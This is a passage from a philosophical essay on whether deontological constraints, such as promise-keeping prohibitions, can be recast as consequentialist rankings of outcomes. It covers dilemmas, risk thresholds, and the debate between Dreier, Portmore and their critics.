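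Brown objects that too many rankings of pairs fit the theory. Nobody ever chooses between the world in which Abe breaks a promise, considered from Abe's position, and the world in which Bert breaks one, considered from Bert's, so we can rank either above the other without changing any verdict. If one ranking fits, several do, and no theory can maximize exactly one. Brown thinks agent-relative theories tell each person to maximize something different instead of a single good, though he doesn't think they are incoherent. He makes the same objection to rankings that vary with the menu, which would otherwise accommodate satisficing.

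The objection depends largely on the words "exactly one". The competing rankings differ only in comparisons that affect nobody's choices, and we can drop those comparisons by giving each agent a separate ranking of worlds. Brown's own proof uses agent neutrality only to extend one agent's ranking to everyone else. Without that condition, dominance and the absence of dilemmas still give each agent exactly one complete ranking that fits the verdicts about what he may do. If we count Ann today and Ann tomorrow as different agents, the same holds for time-relative value. So a theory of side constraints that has no dilemmas and satisfies dominance can be written as maximization, with values that stay fixed for each agent. The rewritten theory no longer relies on a good that everyone shares, and whether it still counts as consequentialism is partly a matter of definition.

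Brown also rejects incomplete rankings because of uniqueness. Suppose one world ranks above another exactly when the other has less than 0.8 times its well-being, and an act is right if no available world ranks above its outcome. These rules give every verdict in the satisficing table. World 2 ranks below World 3, because 80 is less than 96, but neither World 1 nor World 2 ranks above the other. Satisficing thus maximizes an incomplete ranking. But it maximizes more than one, since two different worlds with the same well-being could be either equally good or unranked, and the same acts would be right. Brown proves that if only one such ranking can fit a theory, no two different worlds can ever be equally good, which he finds unattractive. The proposal can't be written as an expected-value calculation anyway, because fixed utilities can't represent an incomplete ranking.

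### Which choices people can face

Brown assumes that any agent could face any finite menu of worlds, including worlds in which the agent never exists. He admits this is unrealistic and that he could have been more charitable to consequentializers. If we count only worlds that an agent could bring about, there may be no world that two different agents could both choose, and agent neutrality would then exclude nothing. Brown acknowledges this as a possible route to consequentializing but doesn't pursue it.

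The case of Abe and Bert shows how the route would work. If Abe makes the choice, the resulting world contains a decision by Abe about whether to prevent Bert's breach. If Bert makes it, the world contains Bert's decision instead. A complete description therefore gives four worlds where the argument against side constraints counted two:

- Abe decides, and he keeps his promise while Bert breaks his.
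- Abe decides, and he breaks his promise so that Bert keeps his.
- Bert decides, and he keeps his promise while Abe breaks his.
- Bert decides, and he breaks his promise so that Abe keeps his.

Values of 1, 0, 1 and 0 reproduce the side constraint, and Abe, Bert and everyone else can share them.

This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. Brown holds that agent-neutral values can't represent side constraints, while Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, argue that such values can represent almost any moral theory. The premises that Peterson reports for their theorem wouldn't be enough to reconcile the two claims. If Abe and Bert could face the same two worlds, neutral values would have to rank each world above the other, which is impossible. Neutral values can therefore represent a side constraint only if the agents to whom it gives conflicting verdicts never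 have the same outcomes to choose from, whereas Brown assumes that such agents can.

Restricting the choices in this way affects what bystanders should hope for. When Abe's choice also affects Carl, the neutral values imply that it is better, and not just better relative to Abe, for Abe to keep his promise while Bert and Carl break theirs. A bystander who wants the best outcome should then hope that Abe keeps his promise, whereas on the agent-relative version she should hope that he breaks it. Both versions permit the same acts, so we can't use verdicts about acts to determine which version describes the theory's values correctly.

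The restriction also undermines dominance, although Brown mentions only agent neutrality. A complete description of a world presumably includes what the agent could have done instead. World 1 with World 3 available is then a different world from World 1 without it, so no world appears on two menus. Worlds can then have fixed values under satisficing, but only because each world's description includes its menu. Dietrich and List advise against including features of the context in the options, because we could then no longer ask whether an option permissible in one context would be permissible in another.

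### When every option is wrong

However finely we describe the worlds, a complete ranking of finitely many options has at least one at the top, so moral dilemmas remain a problem. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of David, who has promised to call his wife at exactly five o'clock and has forgetfully promised to call a friend at the same time. He can call his wife, call his friend or call neither. Under a theory that makes all three wrong, he faces a prohibition dilemma. Under one that requires him to make each call, although he can't make both, he faces an obligation dilemma.

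According to the Stanford entry, Dreier responds that theories with prohibition dilemmas aren't plausible, so consequentializers needn't accommodate them. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible. He counts his result in consequentialism's favor, because a view that excludes something disputable isn't empty.

Others have tried to make room for dilemmas by changing the ranking. One proposal leaves the two calls unranked and permits only an option that ranks at least as high as every alternative. Neither call meets that standard, so both are wrong. Brown thinks this proposal rests on a misunderstanding of what it is to be best. Suppose he promises to show you one of Britain's most impressive sights, unsurpassed by any other, and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You later learn that Stonehenge is neither more impressive, less impressive, nor equally impressive. He has kept his promise, because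 nothing surpasses the cathedral. By the same reasoning, an option that nothing outranks is one of the best, so it can't be wrong under consequentialism.

Suikkanen objects that the proposal creates dilemmas in the wrong cases. Suppose the value of keeping promises and the value of not harming people are incomparable. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and an evil demon then tells you that if you go, she will suffer 20 years of excruciating pain. The proposal implies that both going and staying away are wrong, although you should obviously stay away. One could reply that the two values are incomparable only within a certain range, but it is hard to see any reason for choosing that range except that it puts the dilemmas where we wanted them. Suikkanen examines five strategies, including versions of satisficing and of dual rankings, and concludes that each either produces dilemmas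 in unintuitive cases or relies on assumptions with no independent support.

Peterson suggests a cyclical ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A, so every option is outranked by another. This fits David's case poorly, because calling neither person would have to outrank one of the calls unless each call outranked the other. As with Maurice's cycle, no fixed utilities could represent the ranking.

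Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, argues that all the earlier approaches are inadequate and that consequentializers should include impossible acts in the calculation. In David's case, we would add the option of calling both people at five. If each broken promise counts as −1, calling both scores 0, calling either one scores −1, and calling neither scores −2. The best option is one he can't perform, so everything he can do is wrong. The ranking is complete, has no cycles, and uses ordinary numbers. It also puts calling neither below calling one. Talbot thinks that consequentializers should represent such degrees of wrongness, along with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties about what to do if one is going to act wrongly anyway.

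But the impossible options need limits. If any act we can imagine counts, Ann's options include keeping her promise and still getting the 10 that she can have only by breaking it. That option would outrank everything she can actually do, so she would face a dilemma whenever she had to give something up. In David's case, calling both people belongs among the options because he owes both calls, whereas Ann doesn't owe anyone the extra benefit. A consequentializer who chooses the impossible options this way has to know the agent's duties before listing the options.

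## Prohibitions when the outcome is uncertain

So far, Ann has known which of her acts would break a promise, even when she didn't know whether her plan would work. People often lack that knowledge. A judge can't be certain that a defendant is guilty, and someone may only half remember making a promise. Counting a violation as part of the outcome settles how bad a known violation is, but not how much a chance of one matters. An expected-value calculation multiplies the penalty for a violation by its probability. Many deontologists can't accept that answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute constraints among the things that may be hard to accommodate in expected-utility theory.

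### Finite penalties

Suppose Ann isn't sure that she made the promise, and let q be the probability that she did. With a penalty of k for breaking it, her plan has an expected value of 8 − qk, against 6 for doing what she may have promised. If k is 5, she goes ahead with the plan whenever q is below 0.4. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers the plan's expected value by 0.05, whether the risk rises from 1 to 2 percent or from 98 to 99, and an extra 0.05 units of benefit always offsets it.

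Even when Ann is certain that she promised, a large enough prize outweighs any fixed penalty. With a penalty k of 5 and a prize of 100, breaking the promise scores 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75, against 6 for keeping it. A penalty of 80 would make keeping the promise score higher for any prize below 107.5, so a finite penalty can match an absolute rule if we know how large the prizes can get. But the higher penalty also rules out plans with only a small risk of breaking a promise. With the original prize of 10, Ann would now give up her plan if there were more than a 2.5 percent chance that she had promised.

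Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, makes this objection with larger numbers. Suppose you may not violate some constraint even to save a million lives. The penalty for violating it must then be greater than the value of a million lives. Suppose also that you can save ten thousand people by an act you think is probably fine. A few morally sensitive people believe a constraint forbids it, and you give them a 1 percent chance of being right. One percent of the penalty is greater than the value of ten thousand lives, so by this calculation you should let the ten thousand die, which Pruss finds very implausible.

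A moderate deontologist, who thinks that a large enough benefit can justify breaking any rule, can avoid the problem by using a smaller penalty. Huemer (2010) recommends this view in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If there is a reason of weight W against an act that is certain to violate a duty, there is a reason of weight p × W against an act that has probability p of violating it. Rights and justice can still be very important, but they no longer have absolute priority.

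### Infinite penalties

In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) ask whether decision theory is biased toward consequentialism. They conclude that the standard theory can accommodate plausible versions of other ethical theories, but that some variations fit less easily. For absolutism, they propose two axioms, which Tarsney quotes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*: any outcome of an absolutely prohibited act has a utility of −∞, and any outcome of an absolutely obligatory act has one of +∞. For less strict duties, they use very large finite numbers.

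They don't claim that these numbers explain anyone's conduct. A model with infinite utilities may correctly predict when a Kantian will refuse to lie, but her reason for refusing isn't that she believes lies are infinitely bad.

An infinite penalty outweighs any finite prize, but it also remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. If Ann thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she made a promise her plan would break, the plan is worth 0.001 × (−∞) plus a finite amount, which is −∞. Breaking a promise she certainly made is also worth −∞, so the calculation treats the two acts as equally bad.

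Huemer points out that nearly everything Ann could do might break some promise she has forgotten. If every act therefore has an expected value of −∞, they all tie, and a rule that permits any act with the highest expected value permits all of them, including known violations. If the prohibition instead excludes any risk of a violation, every act is wrong. Under the second axiom, an act with some chance of violating one duty and some chance of fulfilling another has an expected value of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Tarsney finds it implausible and ad hoc to avoid these problems by insisting that rational people always give such outcomes zero probability.

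### Lexical penalties

We can avoid infinite sums by giving each outcome two numbers. The first is −1 if the outcome includes a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and the second measures the benefit. We average each number separately, rank acts by the first average, and use the second only to break ties. A plan with one chance in a thousand of breaking a promise then scores −0.001 on the first number, compared with −1 for a plan that is certain to break one. This ranking of gambles satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity.

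Exact ties in risk are rare in practice, so the benefits hardly ever affect the lexical ranking. Suppose one rescue plan has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a promise and saves one person, while another has a two-in-a-million chance and saves a thousand. The lexical ranking puts the first plan above the second because its risk is lower.

Consequentialists who rank goods lexically have the same problem. Huemer's example is Derek Parfit's Perfectionism, which holds that no quantity of lesser goods makes up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone might produce a masterpiece if we paid for enough training, though for most people the chance is tiny. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority over lesser goods, all charitable donations should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

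### A threshold for risk

If the prohibition instead applied only to acts that are certain to violate it, it would hardly ever apply, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is a threshold. For example, an act could be absolutely forbidden if it has at least a 5 percent chance of violating a duty, while a large enough benefit could justify an act with a lower chance.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object to this with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. The prohibition allows you to kill someone who is trying to murder others, but never someone who threatens them innocently. Suppose each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. That risk is below the threshold, so each shot is permitted on its own. But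 the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above the threshold, so shooting both is forbidden.

Huemer's version of the principle is that if you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The phrase "whether or not" is needed because of cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both, where cutting one wire changes what happens when you cut the other. Shooting one skier, however, doesn't change whether the other is innocent.

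A fixed finite penalty for each innocent death avoids this difficulty. If each shot is worth its risk, so are both together, because their benefits and expected penalties are additive. (The expected number of innocent deaths is 0.08, slightly more than the 0.0784 probability of at least one, because the expectation counts twice the case in which both skiers are innocent.) According to Tarsney, Seth Lazar takes a broadly expectational approach like this, which Tarsney thinks gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. But Lazar's *Anton's Game* (2016) explores the shortcomings of a simple expected-value approach when choices repeat, including how to treat tiny probabilities and sunk costs, and whether there are independent reasons against imposing risks.

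### Where a threshold could come from

Even without the skiers, one might wonder why a 4.9 percent risk should be acceptable and a 5.1 percent risk absolutely forbidden. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing the dominated option seems hard to justify.

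In his example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Apart from any promise, going to the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than either, and breaking one is worse. If there is a one-half chance that he promised, the options compare as follows.

| | Chance of at least 5 | Chance of at least 20 | Chance of keeping a promise |
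|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates, so he must help Petunia. If the chance is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has a 0.49 chance, so dominance no longer requires him to paint. The argument uses only the order of the four outcomes, so the result is the same whether breaking a promise is worth −∞ or −9,001.

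But the argument depends on ranking a kept promise above an afternoon at the game. If painting were worth 5 whether or not he had promised, any doubt about the promise would give the game a chance of reaching 20 that painting lacked, so dominance would require him to paint only if he were certain he had promised. This matters for prohibitions like the one on killing, because most of us refrain from killing every day, and it would be odd to say that we achieve something better than every ordinary good by doing so.

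A threshold of one half is also very lenient. It would let a judge sentence a defendant who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent, which almost nobody would accept. Tarsney replies that dominance may not be the only requirement, and that dominance at least rules out acts that are as likely as not to violate a duty. He adds that if the agent is also uncertain about the background value of his options, dominance can lower the threshold to nearly zero and make it depend on the stakes.

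### Single acts, whole plans and individual victims

Tarsney answers Jackson and Smith by assessing each choice separately. A deontologist who won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later already refuses to weigh violations in one choice against violations in another. On this view, only the risk of each individual shot is compared with the threshold, so shooting both skiers is permissible if each shot is.

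Jackson and Smith anticipate this by supposing you are a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says you would still be making two choices, since you could have spared either man. But if the only shot available would kill both, you face a single choice with a risk of 7.84 percent, and you are not permitted to fire. Whether you may kill two people with one bullet then depends on whether you could have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

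He thinks absolutists can't avoid a drawback this serious, and gives a series of cases to show why. If someone may take a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then presumably a thousand people may each take such a risk, with different potential victims, and one person may do so a thousand times in her life. She could also take all the risks at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or one master button that does the same. In the next case there are no separate buttons, so she has only one choice. Then the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and finally she is told their names. If every step is acceptable, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand, and absolutism is false. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should reject the step that removes the separate buttons.

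The opposite reply is to apply the threshold to whole plans. You may then shoot one skier but not both. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was just under 0.005 percent, a thousandth of the threshold here, the chance of having punished someone innocent would pass 5 percent after about a thousand convictions. If each person has to count only her own risks, a juror who has already convicted someone must demand stronger evidence than a juror who hasn't, even in the same trial.

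Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, apply the threshold to each potential victim instead. Each skier has a claim not to be wronged, but the two together are not a further person with another claim. Shooting both is therefore permissible if the risk of wronging each is low enough. This also explains how criminal justice can be permissible even though it is nearly certain to punish some innocent people, since it imposes only a small risk on any one of us.

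The view has implausible implications when an act is certain to wrong somebody and only the victim's identity is uncertain. Huemer supposes that the limit on the risk to any individual is 10 percent, and imagines a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. Shooting the brother exceeds the limit, but each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10 percent, so on this view the soldier must destroy the city. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a virus that will escape if you drive to the shop for running shoes, and that will almost certainly kill exactly one of the world's seven billion people. The risk to each person is negligible, but surely you may not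 drive.

### Rules about endangering people

Tenenbaum thinks these difficulties come from assuming that a theory must handle risk by multiplying probabilities by values. Multiplying them makes sense if the aim is to bring about as much of something as possible. But if lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, saying something that has a one-in-ten chance of being false doesn't necessarily express a tenth as much disrespect as lying does.

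On his account, duties govern intentional acts, and what a person knows affects which acts he can perform intentionally. Suppose he promised to get something for his wife but has forgotten what. Yogurt is the most likely candidate, though still not very likely. He has to find out what he promised, rather than buy yogurt because it has the highest "expected promise keeping". If he can't find out, he can no longer intentionally keep the promise, though he may owe his wife an apology or something else instead.

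Separate rules cover risky acts. For example, you may not endanger someone's life except for a very significant good, but you may impose trivial risks for small ones. Whether an act endangers someone depends on more than the probability that it kills them. Tenenbaum reports that he is such a poor shot that firing at a man from ten meters away might be less likely to kill the man than driving him home, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him.

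These categories have vague boundaries, which is a problem for an expected-value calculation. Suppose you may not shoot an attacker because a bystander is running into the line of fire. Aiming a millimeter to one side would slightly reduce the risk to her. Tenenbaum thinks such a small change can't make the shot permissible. But an expected-value calculation has an exact point at which shooting and not shooting are equally good, so in some cases a millimeter must be enough.

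Treating nearly equal values as equal doesn't fully solve this. In another of his cases, three people are drowning in each of two bays. You have a 0.98 chance of reaching one bay in time and a 0.97 chance of reaching the other, and it seems permissible to choose between them by tossing a coin. The expected numbers of people saved are 2.94 and 2.91, which are close. With a thousand people in each bay, the expected numbers are 980 and 970. If tossing a coin is still permissible, a difference of ten expected lives must count as negligible, although a difference of one life matters when the choice is between certainly saving one person and certainly saving two.

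For the skiers, Tenenbaum would replace the threshold with a knowledge requirement, so that you may shoot someone if and only if you know that he is a murderous aggressor. There are then no probabilities to add up across shots. But a soldier might know this about each person he shoots without knowing, at the start of a long war, that he will never make a mistake. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible. For instance, you may occasionally take your dog up in the office elevator, even though a colleague, you don't know which, is allergic and might get stuck in there with it. But if you become the elevator operator, you may not bring the dog every day.

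The seriousness of a possible violation still has to affect whether an act is permitted. Tenenbaum imagines that he owns a llama named Larry and charges children $20 to pet it. He knows that Larry doesn't spit, so he may let a girl who hates being spat on pet Larry. Then he learns that llama saliva would leave her in agonizing pain for life. It seems that he should no longer let her, though his evidence about Larry hasn't changed. Tenenbaum suggests that with so much at stake, he no longer knows that Larry won't spit. If so, whether he knows depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which are the two quantities that an expected-value calculation multiplies.

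### Thresholds as expected values

Absolutists who tolerate small risks think a large benefit can justify a small chance of a violation, but that no benefit can justify a large chance. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why it is notoriously difficult to find a value function that fits this view. If some benefit outweighs a small risk, a larger benefit seems to outweigh a larger risk. That inference holds if benefits can grow without limit while the penalty for a violation stays fixed, so it can be blocked by limiting the benefits or by letting the penalty vary.

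One is to put a ceiling on benefits. Let the safe act be worth 0, let the utility of a benefit approach 100 without reaching it, and let any outcome with a violation be worth −1,900. If the chance of a violation is q, the expected utility of an act is always less than

100 × (1 − q) − 1,900 × q = 100 − 2,000q

which is positive only if q is below 0.05. At a risk of 4 percent, a benefit of 90 gives 0.96 × 90 − 0.04 × 1,900 = 10.4, so the act is permissible. At 6 percent, no benefit is large enough. This is a threshold rule in the form of an ordinary expected-utility calculation with fixed, finite numbers.

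Because of the ceiling, saving another million people adds almost nothing once benefits are close to 100. The threshold also depends on the alternative, falling to 2.5 percent if the safe act is worth 50. If the benefit of stopping either skier is already near the ceiling, one shot has an expected utility of almost 96 − 76 = 20, but both together have at most 0.9216 × 100 − 0.0784 × 1,900 = −56.8, so after the first shot the second is no longer worth taking. Because the calculation assesses whole plans, the same problem arises in a long series of criminal trials.

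The other way is to let the penalty grow with the benefit. If an act's benefit is worth b without a violation and −19b with one, its expected utility is (1 − 20q) × b, which is positive when q is below 0.05 and negative when it is above, for any b. A large enough benefit can now justify a 4 percent risk even if the safe act is worth 50. But a violation now counts as worse the more good it does. This implies that someone who is going to kill an innocent person to save others should prefer to save as few as possible.

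A moderate prohibition can be written as an expected-value calculation with a fixed, finite penalty. An absolute prohibition with a risk threshold can be too, but only if benefits have a ceiling or the penalty depends on what the violation achieves. An absolute prohibition that gives any difference in risk priority over every benefit needs pairs of numbers, and infinity is a poor substitute for them. Tarsney's dominance test needs only a ranking of outcomes and takes no expectation. A calculation could match Tenenbaum's rules in clear cases, and he grants that a complicated enough function could probably match almost any set of verdicts. But it would need an exact boundary between trivial risk and serious danger, which his rules don't have.

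## Whether consequentialist and deontological rules remain distinct

Suppose we rewrite Ann's rule as a ranking of outcomes, where an outcome includes the act itself. On the duty version, she may not break a promise, and among the acts that break none she picks the one with the largest benefit. On the ranking version, every outcome in which she breaks a promise ranks below every outcome in which she keeps it, and within each group, outcomes with larger benefits rank higher. Ann then picks the act whose outcome ranks highest. If she knows what her acts would lead to and can avoid breaking a promise, both versions permit the same acts, and it is unclear whether their defenders would still disagree about anything.

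### Two notations for one theory

Dreier thinks consequentialist and deontological rules wouldn't remain distinct. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes his 2011 claim that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are "really just notational variants of one another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to giving the temperature of boiling water as 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. In 1993, Dreier wrote that "every moral view is consequentialist", and that the remaining question is whether the good is the same for every agent.

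His argument assumes that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, and that nothing matters in a moral view except its verdicts. Brown's theorem puts the first premise in doubt for some theories. The second looks false, because moral theories also explain why acts are right or wrong.

Dreier defends the second premise with an example from John Rawls, who held that equality doesn't make an outcome good but helps make the act that produces it right. Someone else might call equality a good feature of the outcome. If equality counts for exactly as much in both people's verdicts, Dreier thinks they would soon realize that they differ only in how they use the word "good". By the same reasoning, "Ann may not break her promise" and "the outcome in which Ann breaks her promise is worse" would be two ways of making the same claim.

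Dreier draws here on the philosopher Philippa Foot, who suggested that we have no notion of a good state of affairs until a moral theory gives us one. He infers that when we call one outcome better than another, we are saying little more than that it is the one to choose. He calls this a suspicion and a hunch, so it is better read as a challenge to say what else goodness could be.

S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* takes up the challenge with a theory Nozick once considered, on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, while the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden ones. Someone who holds this theory has a good reason to call only happiness "good", and can then say that a forbidden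 act sometimes has the better outcome. Ann's duty version has the same form, with benefits in place of happiness.

The comparison with temperature scales also fails. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves every claim about temperature, including how much warmer one day was than another, whereas consequentializing preserves only verdicts about acts. The agent-relative and neutral rankings for Abe gave the same verdicts but differed on what a bystander should hope he does. If both rankings were notational variants of the original theory, they would be variants of each other and couldn't differ in this way. Dreier could reply that hopes aren't part of a moral view. In that case, "notational variant" means only "theory with the same verdicts", and nobody disputes that consequentializing produces such a theory.

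The Stanford entry reports another objection, from Shyam Nair, based on an example of Frank Jackson's. The outcome will be wonderful if Jackson raises both arms, acceptable if he raises neither or only the right, and dreadful if he raises only the left. He is free to raise both, but if he raises his left arm, he won't in fact raise his right. Some theorists conclude that he ought not to raise his left arm, while others say he ought to, because he ought to raise both. The two sides rank all the outcomes alike, so they must disagree about how the ranking bears on what he ought to do. This counts against Dreier's reason for the second premise, because it suggests that "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" are separate notions. It doesn't show that two theories can agree on every verdict and still differ, since the two sides give different verdicts here.

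### Why Portmore and Dreier can't both be right

Andrew Schroeder finds three separate arguments among philosophers who consequentialize, although they often appear to be on the same side. In the intuitive argument, Portmore starts from the thought that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Many people find this compelling, including some who reject utilitarianism because of its verdicts. Portmore argues that if we keep this thought but change how outcomes are ranked, we get a more attractive theory than either utilitarianism or its usual rivals. In the assimilation argument, Dreier claims that the rivals were consequentialist all along. The pragmatic argument recommends the consequentialist form only because it is useful, for instance for handling risk, and leaves open which theory is true.

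The intuitive and assimilation arguments are incompatible. If "the best outcome" just means "the outcome to choose", then it is true by definition that one may always bring about the best outcome, and this can't be a reason to prefer one moral theory to another. The ranking version of Ann's rule also can't be more attractive than the duty version if they are the same theory. Portmore's argument therefore succeeds only if Dreier's fails. The pragmatic argument is compatible with both. Dreier needs it because he accepts that we could equally well put every theory in deontological form, so he must have some other reason for choosing the consequentialist one.

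Portmore's argument also assumes that a theory loses nothing equally attractive when we rewrite it. Frances Kamm, for example, bases constraints on people's inviolability, a status that makes it impermissible to treat them in certain ways. Our acts can cause people to be violated but can't change whether they have this status. A ranking that counts violations as bad therefore values something other than inviolability. Andrew Schroeder doubts that argument can settle whether this loss outweighs the appeal of being allowed to do what is best, because people find different things compelling.

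Benjamin Sachs adds that Portmore's success would help his opponents too. Once Portmore has found a ranking of what Ann ought to prefer that fits her duties, a defender of the duty version can adopt it and so "accept the fruits of the consequentialist's labor". Both sides would then agree that Ann may always bring about the outcome she ought to prefer. Portmore can still claim that his theory differs, but only in how it explains Ann's duties.

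### Which fact explains the other

On Portmore's view, Ann is wrong to break her promise because she ought to prefer the outcome in which she keeps it. His critics reverse this explanation. According to the Stanford entry, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued in the first half of the twentieth century that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking them is wrong.

The ranking can't explain anything unless we can understand it without already knowing what Ann ought to do. Mark Schroeder doubts that we can. Suppose that Ann loses 4 units of benefit by keeping her promise, and that her keeping it leads Bert and Carl to break theirs. This outcome is worse for Ann and worse overall, but a defender of agent-relative value must say that it is better relative to Ann. "This is where I get lost," Schroeder writes in a passage that Hurley quotes in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*.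 He understands "good" and "good for someone", but "good relative to someone" is neither.

If the phrase just means "what Ann ought to bring about", the ranking restates the verdict. Hurley points out that this can easily happen when we rank outcomes to match verdicts we already have, as in the Footian Procedure. The ranking is then an "explanatory fifth wheel", since we could remove it without losing any of the explanation.

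Portmore's talk of what Ann ought to prefer is at least ordinary English. The Stanford entry supports him with a case in which Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and my child is in the smaller group. I may think that Sergio ought to save the larger group and still think that I ought to prefer that he save my child. So a judgment about what someone ought to prefer isn't always a restated judgment about what someone ought to do. But my preference is about another person's act, while Ann's is about her own, and in her case it is much harder to tell which judgment we made first. Portmore's appeal to her special responsibility for what she does gives some independent support, although a critic could say that this responsibility explains the duty directly.

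Portmore also argues more generally that whenever people act intentionally, they aim to make the world go a certain way, even if they only run in order to run. If so, it would be natural for reasons to act to come from reasons to want the ends that the act achieves. The running example seems to me to weaken this argument, because the end is the act itself. If someone has a reason to want to be running, that may simply be because there is a reason to run.

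Christopher Howard objects that Portmore's explanation focuses on the agent instead of the victim. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The obvious reason not to kill is the value of the person you would kill, but the ranking seems to replace this with your preference for not killing anyone yourself. The Stanford entry replies that the reason for this preference can come from the victim. You owe him respect, so you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill him, and this makes killing him wrong. Similarly, what Ann owes her brother could explain why she ought to prefer keeping her promise to him, which would explain why breaking it is wrong.

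This reply leaves the two versions very close, since both start with what Ann owes her brother and end with the same prohibition. They still differ in what would follow if she rejected the middle step, that she has more reason to care about her own promises than about other people's. On Portmore's view, she would have to give up the ban on breaking one promise to prevent two other people from breaking theirs, while on the duty version she could keep it. The Stanford entry uses a similar test to separate utilitarianism from the view that we must maximize happiness because God wills it. Someone who holds the religious view would have to stop believing that we must maximize happiness if she became convinced that God wills cruelty.

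### Which properties matter

Dietrich and List compare moral theories that give the same verdicts for different reasons to scientific theories that fit the same observations but explain them differently. Some philosophers think the choice between such scientific theories doesn't matter, because a theory only has to fit the observations. Others think at most one of the explanations is true. Dietrich and List take the second view of moral theories, so they want a formal description of a theory to include its reasons as well as its verdicts.

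Their description has two parts. For each context K, a set N(K) lists the properties that matter morally in that context. A weighing relation compares sets of properties. Let N(x, K) be the properties in N(K) that option x has in K. Option x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) weighs at least as much as N(y, K) for every available option y.

Dietrich and List call a theory structurally consequentialist if the only properties that matter in it are those an option has whatever the context. A meal is vegetarian whatever else is on the menu, for example, but whether it has the most calories also depends on the other meals. The rule of Sen's polite guest is not structurally consequentialist, because whether it is polite to take an apple depends on what else is in the bowl.

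They apply the test to a well-known case of Bernard Williams's. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine of them if a passerby named Jim kills the tenth. An option consists of a number of deaths and the name of the killer. Under a theory that requires minimizing deaths, only the number matters, so the theory is consequentialist and Jim must accept. Under a theory that forbids killing, what matters is whether the person choosing is the killer. "Ten deaths, killed by the captain" has this property when the captain is choosing but not when Jim is. Because the property depends on the context, the theory isn't consequentialist, and it requires Jim to refuse.

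The duty version of Ann's rule seems to belong with the ban on killing. Suppose either Ann or Bert will break a promise, and consider the choice first as Ann's and then as Bert's. We can specify what matters in two ways.

| | When Ann chooses | When Bert chooses | Consequentialist by the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same property for everyone | whether the chooser breaks a promise | whether the chooser breaks a promise | no |
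| Different property for each person | whether Ann breaks a promise | whether Bert breaks a promise | yes |

Both specifications forbid Ann to break her promise when she chooses and Bert to break his when he does, provided that options with the listed property always weigh less than options without it. The second specification uses only properties of options, because "Ann breaks a promise" is true of an outcome no matter who is choosing. The theory is therefore consequentialist on the second specification but not on the first, although the verdicts are the same.

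Dietrich and List give a pair of specifications like this for ethical egoism, the view that each person should pursue his own interest. What matters can be "the chooser's welfare" for everyone, or "Jim's welfare" when Jim chooses and "the captain's welfare" when the captain does. But for the ban on killing, they assume that the list of admissible properties is too limited to let us replace "the chooser kills" in this way. That assumption needs a defense, because "Jim kills" is no more artificial than "Jim's welfare". A better reason to prefer the first specification is that it gives everyone the same rule, while the second needs a new entry for each person.

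Dietrich and List distinguish consequentialism from teleological structure, which requires only that the weighing relation be transitive and that every set of properties weigh at least as much as itself. The duty version can have this structure without being consequentialist. But the two versions differ when Ann can't avoid breaking a promise. The ranking version permits whichever breach brings the largest benefit. A duty version that makes every breach wrong needs some sets of properties that don't weigh at least as much as themselves, so that even an act with no alternative can be impermissible.

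A description in terms of relevant properties is only as informative as the choice of those properties. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property relevant. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model that lists only the color of the cup predicts her choice correctly but leaves out her reason for it. If we define the relevant properties as her reasons, the model lists the right properties, but we can't then use it to explain what reasons are.

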